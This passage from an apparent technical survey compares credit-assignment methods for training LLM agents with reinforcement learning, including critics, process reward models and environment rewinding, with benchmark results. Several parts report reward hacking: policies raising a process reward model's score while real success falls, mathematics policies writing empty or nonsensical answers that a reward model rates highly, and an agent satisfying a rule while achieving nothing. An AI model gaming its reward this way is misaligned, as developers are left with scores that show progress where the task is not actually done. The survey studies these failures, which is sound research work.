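An ordinary critic also divides the final reward among the steps. With γ = 1, its temporal-difference errors add up to R − V(s₀), which is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the successful purchase. But the critic's prediction has to match the outcome at every step, whereas the contributions from SPA-RL's estimator only have to add up to it. For the wrong-colour attempt, contributions of 0.3, 0.3, −0.6, 0 and 0 fit a reward of zero, and so do five zeros. The estimator can learn to distinguish these two sets only from other attempts that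 share some of the same steps.

If the contributions always add up to the true reward, they leave the goal unchanged. When the estimator makes errors, the policy can gain reward by finding steps that the estimator scores too highly. SPA-RL reported average gains of about 2.5 points in success rate over earlier methods on WebShop, ALFWorld and VirtualHome, a simulated home.

### When successes are rare

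A critic needs successes to learn from, and there may be few at the start of training on a hard task. If the agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a critic that always predicts 0.01 has a mean squared error of only 0.0099, so even perfect predictions would reduce the error very little. At a success rate of one half, the best constant prediction has an error of 0.25. Early training therefore does little to teach the critic to distinguish good turns from bad ones. When λ is close to 1, a constant prediction gives every turn in an attempt nearly the same advantage, so the critic adds little to what GRPO provides. If no attempt on any task succeeds, the critic learns to predict zero and the agent gets no training signal.

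A new critic can predict worse than a constant. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced SAO with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but without pretraining the critic. It reported the critic's *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant and negative for anything worse. When the policy began to learn at step 10, explained variance was about −3 on mathematics problems answered in one response and −5 on problems solved with Python over several turns. It rose above zero around steps 30 and 36 respectively, and until then noise largely drove the policy's updates.

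Their remedy, Li²SAO, starts with GRPO, comparing eight attempts per task, and trains the critic alongside the policy. The critic learns to predict how much better an attempt did than its group, so it can't reduce its error just by recognising easy tasks. It trains only on the part of each attempt after that attempt diverges from those with a different outcome. After at least 60 training steps, the method tests whether the critic ranks more than 65 per cent of success–failure pairs correctly and explains more than a fifth of the variance within groups. Once the averages of both measures stay above these thresholds for ten steps, the method switches to one attempt per task and GAE. Otherwise, it switches after 150 steps.

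The scores are average percentages of correct answers on the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Method | One response, step 100 | One response, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Critic without pretraining | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Without pretraining, the critic slowed the agent's early progress, but on the multi-turn task the agent still finished slightly ahead of GRPO. This fits the idea that a critic is most useful when there are separate decisions to credit, although a lead of 1.4 points on 90 problems is small. The critic's untrained start also can't explain the whole delay on single responses, because training accuracy there fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when the critic's predictions were already better than a constant.

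By step 100, Li²SAO was 7.4 points ahead of GRPO on single responses. That lead is surprisingly large, because for at least the first 60 steps Li²SAO trains the policy on the same group comparison as GRPO. Chance differences between runs may account for part of it.

The other common response is to pretrain the critic on finished attempts. Hou and colleagues call this essential but give no scores for SAO without it, and Li and colleagues pretrained their critic for 50 steps. Pretraining removes the initial noise, but the attempts must still include some successes. *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, by Xu and Ding, takes a simpler approach and replaces the critic network with a running estimate of expected reward. This provides a baseline for a single attempt but doesn't assign credit to its separate turns.

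None of these experiments tests the objection where it is strongest, on tasks the agent almost never solves. SAO's mathematics policy solved 80 per cent of AIME 2025 before reinforcement learning, and GLM-4.5-Air solved nearly 60 per cent of its software tasks. Even the small model in the Li²SAO experiments began at 15 to 19 per cent. On a task where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a critic would need easier related tasks to learn from, or information that the agent lacks.

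## How do process reward models score an agent's steps?

A critic learns only from final rewards, so it learns little about tasks that the agent almost never completes. A process reward model (PRM) can also learn from human labels, demonstrations or a written rubric, or rely on another language model's general knowledge. Some PRMs learn from final rewards, which makes them similar to critics. The source of the step labels determines what a score means and when it is likely to be wrong.

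### Labels from mathematics

Researchers first built PRMs for mathematics. *G3PO* (2026) notes that checking the final answer can reward a correct result reached through flawed logic. Scoring each step can expose the flaw. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) used labels from people who judged the individual steps of solutions.

Because human labels are expensive, a later method called Math-Shepherd replaced them with sampling. As in VinePPO, a model finishes the solution several times from each step. In one common version, the step counts as good if any continuation succeeds.

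Neither kind of label is easy to apply to an agent's steps. A search or a click isn't right or wrong in the way a line of algebra is. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns to the previous page. The mistake does no lasting harm. A step that seems to lead away from the goal can also be necessary, as when an agent has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there.

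Sampled continuations are as hard to obtain for agents as with VinePPO, because each one needs a live environment restored to the same point. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) adds that an agent's actions can have uncertain effects, so the environment may respond differently when an action is repeated.

The any-success rule is also too lenient when an agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose the shopping agent recovers one time in ten after clicking on black. With 16 continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent, so the rule would usually label the mistake as a good step. The average result, about 0.1, would be a much better label.

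### Average returns from repeated attempts

Two separate works use the name AgentPRM. In Choudhury's version, the policy attempts each task several times from the start instead of branching from intermediate points. A program then groups the attempts that took the same action after the same history. The target for that action is the average final reward of those attempts, discounted for delay.

Two of the four shopping attempts began with a good search, and one of those two succeeded, so without discounting the good search gets a target of 0.5. The poor search gets 0. The clicks on blue and black each occur once, so each click's target is the reward of its attempt, 1 for blue and 0 for black. Choudhury notes that far more states occur once than several times. Most steps are therefore labelled with a single outcome, and the PRM has to average out luck by generalising across similar steps,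 as a critic does.

The PRM differs from PPO's critic in how the policy uses it. A critic supplies a baseline for the real reward, whereas here the policy maximises the PRM's score itself:

E[Q(s, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_previous)

Q(s, a) is the PRM's score for action a in state s. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version, because the PRM was trained on that version's attempts and may score unfamiliar behaviour inaccurately. The states come from stored attempts. The policy generates alternative responses to each state, and training favours those the PRM ranks higher, so this stage needs no live environment. Real outcomes are used again only in the next round, when the new policy makes fresh attempts and the PRM is trained on them.

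Over three rounds, a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters improved its success rate on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 64.9 per cent to 73.9, 85.8 and then 88.1 per cent. The third round's gain is about three tasks out of 134. The model reached 91.0 per cent when the PRM was used to select among 16 proposed responses at every turn. The experiments don't include a policy trained on outcome rewards alone, so they show that training on the PRM works but not that step scores were necessary.

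The policy's limited exploration held back success in the first round more than the PRM did. The PRM could already give better actions higher scores, but the policy rarely generated those actions or reached the states where they mattered. When Choudhury kept the same PRM and starting policy but drew half of the training states from an expert's attempts, success peaked at 82 per cent instead of 73.9. Prompting the policy to try varied strategies during training raised the peak to 84 per cent.

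Choudhury also describes InversePRM, which needs no outcome rewards. It learns from the difference

Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy would take there. Training raises this difference for steps from expert demonstrations and lowers it for steps from the agent's own attempts. After two rounds with 10,000 demonstrations, the agent reached 86.6 per cent, compared with 63.4 for an agent that only imitated them and 91.0 for the expert. The labels record who took a step, so a sensible search by the agent counts as a negative example. As the agent approaches the expert's level, more of its negative examples are good steps.

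### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM scores a step by its *promise*, the expected final reward after taking it. It is also trained to predict *progress*, the change in promise from one step to the next. Its labels are computed from complete attempts using temporal-difference learning with GAE, the method used to train critics. Each label combines the actual outcome with the PRM's own predictions for later steps, so the method needs no continuations from intermediate points.

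If eₜ is the PRM's error at step t, its prediction minus the label, the loss for that step is

½eₜ² + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)²

The second part, the progress term, adds no new information about the task, because the progress labels are differences between the promise labels. It penalises errors that change from step to step but does not penalise an error that stays constant. Two hypothetical PRMs for the wrong-colour attempt show why this helps.

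| Step | Label | First PRM | Second PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open item | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Choose black | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every prediction in the table is off by 0.1, so the promise term is the same for both PRMs. But the first PRM gets both changes right, +0.1 and −0.5, while the second scores opening the right item as a step backwards. The progress term therefore adds nothing to the first PRM's loss but adds 0.04 to the second's for each change. When Xi and colleagues removed the progress term, performance fell for every way of using the PRM that they tested.

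The paper claims that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the reward models it was compared with. This figure applies at test time, when an agent makes many attempts at one task and the PRM picks the best. AgentPRM needs about an eighth as many attempts to match the other models. The saving in training is smaller. Labelling by sampled continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions.

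The accuracy gains vary widely. In the widest search that Xi and colleagues ran with a 3B model, AgentPRM reached 76.0 per cent on WebShop, compared with 54.5 for a model trained by labelling every step with the final reward of its attempt. On BabyAI, the scores were 89.8 and 89.1. The search keeps several partial attempts going and returns the one with the best final score, which is easy in a simulator but not in a real shop, where a shopper can't place 64 orders and keep only the best. Xi and colleagues also used the PRM to train agents with PPO on BabyAI and on TextCraft, a crafting game, and report steadier improvement than with the other reward models.

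### A step reward from ranked attempts

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents iStar, a method that trains a second language model on pairs of attempts in which one did better than the other. A step's reward is how much more likely the agent's response is under this model than under the old policy, so the model never has to output a score itself.

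The derivation starts by assuming that every attempt τ has a utility R(τ), and that the probability of ranking attempt τ⁺ above τ⁻ is σ(R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Now consider a model π_φ that maximises expected utility minus β times its divergence from the old policy, π_old. If the environment's replies are deterministic, the best such model is

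π_φ(τ) = π_old(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the utility gives

R(τ) = β log(π_φ(τ) / π_old(τ)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cancels when two attempts are compared. A developer can therefore train π_φ directly on the rankings, by substituting the log-ratios for the utilities and maximising the probability of the observed order. This is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. The probability of an attempt is a product over the agent's responses aₜ, each given the history hₜ, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step:

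rₜ = β log(π_φ(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ))

Suppose the old policy chose blue with probability 0.6 and black with probability 0.4, and training on one successful and one failed attempt moves π_φ to 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the reward is 0.05 × log(0.8/0.6) = +0.014 for blue and 0.05 × log(0.2/0.4) = −0.035 for black. If both attempts opened with the same response, its terms cancel in the comparison, so this pair gives π_φ no training signal for that response.

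The rankings compare whole attempts, so one pair doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the steps that differ. Rankings of every possible attempt would determine it, because the probabilities at each step must sum to 1. With only eight attempts per task, the PRM must generalise from other tasks, as SPA-RL's progress estimator does.

iStar standardises the step rewards over all steps in the group and adds them to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. After standardising, the step rewards have about as much influence as the outcome, however small they were. When every attempt fails, the group provides no ranked pairs, but the PRM can still score its steps using what it learned elsewhere.

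*Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the iStar paper, called the method OPRL. It included a theorem that the step rewards are a shaped form of the hidden utility, so the same policies remain optimal. The theorem assumes that the PRM fits the rankings perfectly. It also concerns the sum of the step rewards, whereas iStar credits each step only with its own reward. The later version omits the theorem from its main text.

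The results below are success rates over three runs, using each run's best validation score. VisualSokoban is the Sokoban puzzle with images. iStar used RLOO as its base method.

| Method | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar clearly improved on RLOO. Its lead over GiGPO is convincing on the puzzle but lies within the spread between runs on WebShop. The puzzle result is also harder to explain than the derivation suggests, because the agent there was a vision-language model and the PRM started from a text-only one. Part of the log-ratio must reflect differences that the two models had before any training on rankings.

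In a single-run comparison on WebShop, RLOO's success rate was 76.6 per cent and iStar's was 89.1 per cent. Adding iStar's step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages, as Self-Guide does with its labels, lowered its success rate to 81.3 per cent. Much of iStar's gain over RLOO seems to come from computing advantages for step rewards and outcome rewards separately.

The method also works when a judge rather than a program ranks the attempts. In SOTOPIA, agents pursue private goals in conversation and GPT-4o grades them from 0 to 10. In hard scenarios, the method raised the score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these gains as "14%" and "48%", but they are increases of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2 and 7 per cent.

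### A rubric for software repairs

A software agent can pass the tests after dozens of pointless commands, or fail them after finding the right function. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a written rubric to tell such attempts apart. For each bug, a language model writes criteria that name the files likely to matter, the kind of edit needed and a reasonable number of steps. The attempt's score s is a weighted sum of how well it meets each criterion.

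The PRM learns from two kinds of pairs. In one, only one of the attempts passed the tests. In the other, a separate language model preferred one of two plausible attempts under the rubric. The reward is then

R = (1 − γ)s for a failure, and R = γ + (1 − γ)s for a success

where γ is a fixed margin between ½ and 1, not a discount factor. With γ = 0.8, failures earn between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 0.8 and 1, so no failure can outscore a success.

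GRPO removes this protection when every attempt fails. It divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in rubric score, as it does with Self-Guide's labels. A failed attempt with a slightly higher score then gets as much reinforcement as a success would.

During reinforcement learning, the PRM scores only the finished attempt, although Han and colleagues describe it as feedback on intermediate steps. Every turn in the attempt gets the same credit, however detailed the rubric. The PRM scores single actions only when the trained agent is in use. The agent then proposes several next commands, the PRM rates the attempt so far with each one added, and the agent runs the command with the highest rating. The PRM must therefore judge unfinished attempts, although it was trained on complete ones. The full method also includes supervised training on synthetic bugs, so its overall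 gains on SWE-bench Verified don't isolate the rubric's effect.

A developer can also create step labels by planting errors. For *GPRM* (2026), a large teacher model inserted and annotated mistakes in solutions, and smaller models learned to detect them. The 4B model slightly outperformed an existing debugging method at finding errors in agent attempts, but the researchers left measuring its effect on agents' success rates to future work.

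### Asking instead of training

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do not use the labels in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*. Their method, DM-PRM, instead uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. After an attempt, Jev is given the task and the log, and it gives the probability that each step made progress. The log ends with a note on whether the attempt succeeded, so the scores are hindsight judgements by an outside model.

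DM-PRM turns the probability p into a credit c and adds it to the advantage from the existing training method:

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A_new = A + wc

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group of attempts, and w is a weight. In ALFWorld, μ is the average over all steps and w is 1.

On WebShop, comparing steps with the same overall average rewarded searching and discouraged buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average, while its searches scored 0.46 and the overall mean was 0.20. In a pilot run, the number of purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three training steps. Fan and colleagues therefore compare each WebShop step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases, and lower w to 0.3.

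Suppose the option clicks in the shopping group have a mean score of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and Jev scores the click on black 0.1 and the click on the correct size 0.7. Their credits are −1 and +1. In the failed attempt, where GRPO assigned −0.58 to every turn, the black click now gets −0.88 and the size click gets −0.28. Training still discourages the correct choice of size, but less than before. If all four attempts had failed, the two clicks would get −0.3 and +0.3.

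The next table shows success rates for a 1.5B model. The second number in each cell is the result after adding DM-PRM. ALFWorld's unseen rooms did not appear in training.

| Base method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3, 90.0 | 63.7, 92.9 | 59.1, 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3, 91.3 | 86.6, 93.5 | 66.1, 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6, 94.0 | 88.3, 93.6 | 73.8, 75.9 |

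The gain from adding DM-PRM to GRPO is large and well supported. On ALFWorld, it appeared in all three runs, and its 95 per cent interval in unseen rooms was 23.4 to 35.1 points. GRPO with DM-PRM also scored higher than plain GiGPO on both benchmarks, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only in unseen rooms. In seen rooms, GiGPO scored higher on two of the six task types, placing two objects (81.1 per cent against 66.7) and heating an object (94.7 against 94.0).

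Fan and colleagues also report that DM-PRM beat PPO, which scored 54.4 per cent in ALFWorld's seen rooms and 51.5 on WebShop. They took those figures from the GiGPO paper and did not run PPO themselves. In Liu and colleagues' WebShop experiments with a 7B model, PPO came within two points of GRPO. The comparison with DM-PRM is therefore weak evidence against critics, especially the pretrained ones that SAO uses.

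The WebShop scores have another problem, which affects other work that uses GiGPO's code. Fan and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the validation goals in that code also occur in training. On a split without this overlap, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2 to 77.0 per cent, with one run each. This gain is smaller than on the usual split.

On ALFWorld, Jev's scores depended more on the kind of step than on whether the attempt succeeded, even though Jev had access to the outcome. The kind of step explained 39 per cent of the variation in scores, and the outcome explained 7 per cent. In nine groups where every attempt failed, steps that reached a new place, opened something or handled an object made up 21 per cent of all steps but 93 per cent of the top-scoring tenth.

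The question supplies some of that knowledge. The ALFWorld version instructs Jev to approve moving to unsearched places and handling objects the task needs, and to reject repeated or useless actions. As a control, the researchers replaced Jev with a rule that accepted any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step. Success after 60 training steps was 11.4 per cent with the rule, 37.1 with plain GRPO and 72.1 with DM-PRM. The policy trained with the rule had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but achieved nothing. A fairer control would also reward visiting new places and handling named objects, since the question tells Jev to approve such actions. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of Jev's judgement from that of the advice people wrote into the prompt.

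DM-PRM needs no training of its own, but the researchers did tune it. They chose the WebShop question from four wordings and set the weight and baseline in pilot runs. Jev's training data is secret, so it may have included similar tasks.

### When the critic comes from the policy's family

*CAPO* (2025), designed for reasoning problems, also prompts a language model instead of training a PRM, but the judge can be the same model as the policy. The judge reads a complete solution and, in one pass, writes a critique that lists the wrong steps. It writes several critiques of each solution, a vote across them decides which steps count as wrong, and training penalises the tokens in those steps.

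Voting reduces random mistakes. If each critique independently catches an error 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five catches it about 84 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help with errors that the judge always misses, including those from any blind spot it shares with the policy. CAPO uses an outside judge if the judge's weights stay fixed, and self-judgement if the current policy does the judging.

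CAPO's error labels suit mathematics better than agent work. An agent can run a needless search without stating anything false, so a judge that lists only errors may give that search the same credit as a useful one. Jev's question about progress can distinguish the two searches.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without PRMs

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tried PRMs early in its work on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining that reward complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, the model's first version, with GRPO and rule-based rewards.

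An agent's steps are mostly easy to define, because each reply from the environment marks the end of a turn. But a turn can contain pages of reasoning, and a single score for the whole turn doesn't show which part was wrong.

Both AgentPRMs avoid the second problem by scoring steps on expected success, which they can estimate from outcomes, rather than on correctness. This works only if some attempts succeed. DM-PRM can score steps even when no attempt succeeds, but its scores are then only as reliable as an outside model's judgment.

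Reward hacking remains a problem. In one of Choudhury's runs, with a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent while its PRM score kept rising. Averaging several PRMs didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose too. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports mathematics policies that learned to write empty or nonsensical answers which the PRM rated highly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem outside process rewards, in which a helpfulness reward model's scores could rise while performance on complex reasoning declined.

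iStar and DM-PRM offer partial protection by keeping the real outcome in every update, whereas Choudhury's policy maximises the PRM's score alone between rounds. iStar also retrains its PRM alongside the policy, which keeps it current but requires a second model in training. DM-PRM avoids retraining by using a fixed model, which can't adapt if the policy finds a weakness in it. Neither method showed a collapse in its published runs. But their largest policy had 8 billion parameters, and R1 had 660 billion, so those runs don't settle whether PRMs are safe to optimise at the scale that concerned DeepSeek.

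## How can step credit be checked against the environment?

A process reward model predicts how useful a step was, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. A developer can avoid some of that risk by measuring what the step changed. Zhang defines the credit for an action as a difference in expected final reward:

credit = E[R if the agent takes a] − E[R if the agent takes a′]

Here a is the action the agent took and a′ is an alternative. Both are taken from the same state, and everything after them must work the same way, including the policy that continues, the turn limit and the scoring rule.

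The credit for a step depends on what it is compared with. In the shopping example, choosing blue leads to a successful purchase 90 per cent of the time and choosing black never does, so the credit for blue over black is 0.9. But the agent picks blue 60 per cent of the time, so it succeeds 54 per cent of the time overall. Compared with that usual behaviour, the credit for blue is 0.36. Both numbers are correct, and the smaller one is the advantage that a critic tries to estimate.

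If the developer can restore a saved state, a step's credit is simple to measure. A program runs the action and lets the policy finish the task, then restores the state and does the same with an alternative action. It subtracts the second final reward from the first. Zhang proves that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the credit.

The program has to restore the environment as well as the transcript. If an agent edited a file in turn 10 and the program gives the model the transcript but a fresh copy of the code, the model will continue as if the edit were there. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ by chance.

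### Why the transcript may not be enough

A numerical version of Zhang's hidden-coin example shows what can go wrong without restoration. Suppose a shop gives half its visitors a new checkout page and the other half the old one. The agent sees the page, but the log doesn't record which version it was. The agent always clicks a button on the new page and presses Enter on the old one, and every purchase succeeds. Here are two worlds that would produce this log.

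| Page | Logged action and reward | Untried action, world A | Untried action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Button, 1 | Enter, 0 | Enter, 1 |
| Old | Enter, 1 | Button, 1 | Button, 0 |

In world A, the button works on both pages and Enter works on one, so their average rewards are 1 and 0.5, and the credit for the button over Enter is +0.5. In world B, Enter works on both pages and the button works on one, so the credit is −0.5. The logs are identical in both worlds, so a judge that reads only the logs can't determine even the sign of the credit, however capable it is. Restoring a new checkout page and pressing Enter would show which world is the real one.

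Logs can be enough if they record everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, and if the agent sometimes takes each action in the same recorded state. Adding the page version to the log would meet only the first condition, because the agent never presses Enter on the new page.

### Rewinding an attempt to test one segment

VinePPO and some process reward models sample continuations from many intermediate points, which takes a lot of compute for agents. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which tests only one short segment per task. ProVer uses a language model to choose the segment and real outcomes to score it.

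In ProVer, the policy first attempts a task eight times. If one, two or three attempts succeed, a judge reads the shortest success and looks through the failures for a recurring difficulty. It then picks a segment of up to four consecutive turns that got the successful attempt past that difficulty. A program restores the environment and the agent's history to the point just before the segment, and the policy continues from there eight times. The same is done from the point just after the segment. The segment's estimated credit is the success rate from the later point minus the success rate from the earlier one. If the credit is positive, ProVer adds it to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens.

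Suppose two of eight shopping attempts succeed. ProVer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so every turn of a successful attempt starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In one of these attempts, the judge picks the click on blue. Three of eight continuations from before the click succeed, compared with seven of eight from after it, so the click gets a bonus of 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. Its total advantage is 1.25, and the other turns keep 0.75.

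Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a segment's effect. If a segment has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time from both before and after it, the estimate is still positive 40 per cent of the time. ProVer ignores negative estimates, so such a segment receives an average bonus of about 0.1. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

The agents were trained on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool. The table shows scores averaged over all three. SPO-chain also measures success rates from restored states, but it cuts successful attempts into equal parts instead of asking a judge where to measure.

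| Method | Qwen3.5-2B (%) | Qwen3.5-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

ProVer beat GRPO by 5.4 and 4.3 points at the two model sizes, which are relative gains of 9.91 and 7.12 per cent. More sampling alone doesn't explain these gains, because extra attempts did not improve GRPO. CriticSearch used the same judge model but turned the judge's labels directly into credit, and it did worse than ProVer on average at both model sizes. With the larger model, ProVer's policy wrote 2.4 to 16.8 per cent more tokens per training step than GRPO's, depending on the task.

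The judge's choice of segments mattered as much as the measurement. When Jung and colleagues picked segments at random and tested them in the same way, the 4B agent averaged 59.7 per cent, no better than with GRPO. On the search task, 19.5 per cent of the random segments had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5 per cent of those the judge picked.

ProVer's headline result came from using the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. Other judges produced weaker agents. The 4B agent averaged 62.4 per cent with the full GPT-5.4, 61.5 with the smallest GPT-5.4 model and 62.8 with an open 9-billion-parameter model. Since the scores don't follow the size of the judge, differences of two or three points may well be chance, including ProVer's lead over CriticSearch with the larger model. The published spreads cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

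ProVer makes no change to a group without a success, and it never adds blame to a harmful turn. It also works only where a program can rewind the environment, such as a simulated shop or a fixed collection of documents. An agent can't take back an email to a real customer or a payment from a real account.

### Waiting for the same state to come up again

GiGPO uses states that several attempts happen to share, so it needs no rewinding. All attempts at a task start in the same place, and agents often return to a page or room they have already visited. Feng and colleagues store these states in a lookup table and compare what followed each action taken from the same state. This adds less than 0.002 per cent to the training time.

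The paper illustrates this with a page of search results. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks to the next page and fails. With a final reward of 1 and a discount of 0.95 per turn, the three actions on the results page compare as follows.

| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Difference from the mean |
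|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the second item | 0.95³ = 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

GiGPO ranks the actions correctly, as Feng and colleagues point out, but opening the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered. Discounting makes that advantage only slightly smaller than the one for opening the right item. GiGPO's comparison is also a much noisier estimate of credit than ProVer's, because each action here has one continuation, whereas ProVer samples eight from each point.

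The two visits to the results page aren't quite the same state either, because on the second visit the agent already knows that the second item is wrong. This knowledge makes it more likely to open the first item and more likely to succeed afterwards, so the comparison gives the click some credit that belongs to the earlier mistake. Zhang's result would require both the page and the agent's history to match.

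Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO improves on GRPO by more than 12 per cent on ALFWorld and more than 9 per cent on WebShop. Jung and colleagues found a smaller gain on ALFWorld, where their 4B agent scored 97.0 per cent with GiGPO and 93.8 with GRPO. On WebShop, their agent scored lower with GiGPO (40.9) than with GRPO (45.7).

The main limit is that a state may never recur, especially in long tasks with many possible states. After a few dozen turns of a software repair, two attempts will rarely have made the same edits and read the same files. An action taken in a state that never recurs is compared only with itself, so its local advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

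### Facts that turn up in correct answers

Search agents seldom share a whole history, but they often find the same fact. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses this overlap. Its agent, FactAgent, writes each useful finding into a list of short facts, and a program groups facts that mean the same thing. If N attempts in a group contain a fact and S of them answer correctly, the fact's estimated utility is

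V = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − (the group's success rate)

The 0.5 and the 1 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few attempts.

Suppose three of eight attempts correctly answer the question about the architect's birthplace, a success rate of 0.375. Four attempts recorded that the architect was born in Lyon, and three of those succeeded. The fact's utility is 3.5/5 − 0.375 = +0.325. Five attempts recorded the number of seats in the concert hall, and one of those succeeded, so that fact's utility is 1.5/6 − 0.375 = −0.125.

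FactAgent adds up the utilities of the facts on the list, passes the sum through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, and rewards the change in the result. An attempt that records the seats and then Lyon earns about +0.32 for Lyon. A fifth of this goes to the search that found the page and the rest to the turn that wrote the fact down. FactAgent then adds half of each amount to that turn's outcome advantage.

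These utilities measure association, not credit in Zhang's sense, and with eight attempts they can be badly misleading. If a useless fact appears in only one attempt and that attempt happens to succeed, its utility is 1.5/2 − 0.375 = +0.375, higher than the birthplace's. If every attempt fails, every fact still gets a positive utility, and a fact found in only one attempt gets the highest, 0.25. The agent is then rewarded for recording almost anything new. The paper presents its reward as potential-based shaping that preserves the best policy, but the theorem doesn't apply because the utilities depend on how the attempts ended. RePro's hindsight estimates have the same problem.

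The trained agent still did well with Qwen2.5-7B, giving exact answers to 51.2 per cent of questions from seven sets, against 48.0 for the strongest competing method. Without the fact rewards it reached only 40.5 per cent, below the 43.2 of Search-R1, a standard search agent trained on outcomes. The drop from 51.2 to 40.5 overstates what the rewards would add to an ordinary search agent. FactAgent must record a fact before it answers or lose its final reward, and it sees only its list of facts and the latest page of results. An agent that learns this routine from outcomes alone is at a disadvantage.

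### Checking for a known result

When the correct answer is known, a program can check whether it appears in what the agent finds. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, trained an agent that may search Wikipedia once before answering. The search turn earns 0.2 if the tool call works and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The final response earns separate rewards for a correct answer and for its format. Training computes a separate advantage for the search turn, so a good search can earn credit even when the agent then misreads the page.

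The agent learned to call the tool every time, and half its answers matched exactly. Agents trained with one advantage for the whole attempt often stopped searching, and 20 to 30 per cent of their answers matched. This is good evidence that the check teaches an agent to use its tool, but the task involved only one search, so it provides little evidence about long tasks.

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) applies a similar check to attempts with many searches. It records the first search whose results contain the answer. If none does, a program tries queries built from the answer itself to find out whether the collection contains it. This separates agents that saw the answer but gave a different one from agents that searched badly. If the collection lacks the answer, the agent may have made no mistake.

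In both papers, the check searches for the answer as a string of characters, ignoring capitals, so if the answer is "Lyon", a page about the football club Olympique Lyonnais passes. The check also gives no credit for the search that found the architect's name, although the search for the birthplace depended on it.

### Checking what each action changed

A household task has no answer to look for, and an untrained agent may hardly ever complete one. *TRCA* reports that when a 1.5B model attempted several long tasks, 96.5 per cent of the attempts failed and 85.6 per cent of the groups of attempts contained no success. The method checks how each action changes the environment, so it can score steps even in groups where every attempt failed.

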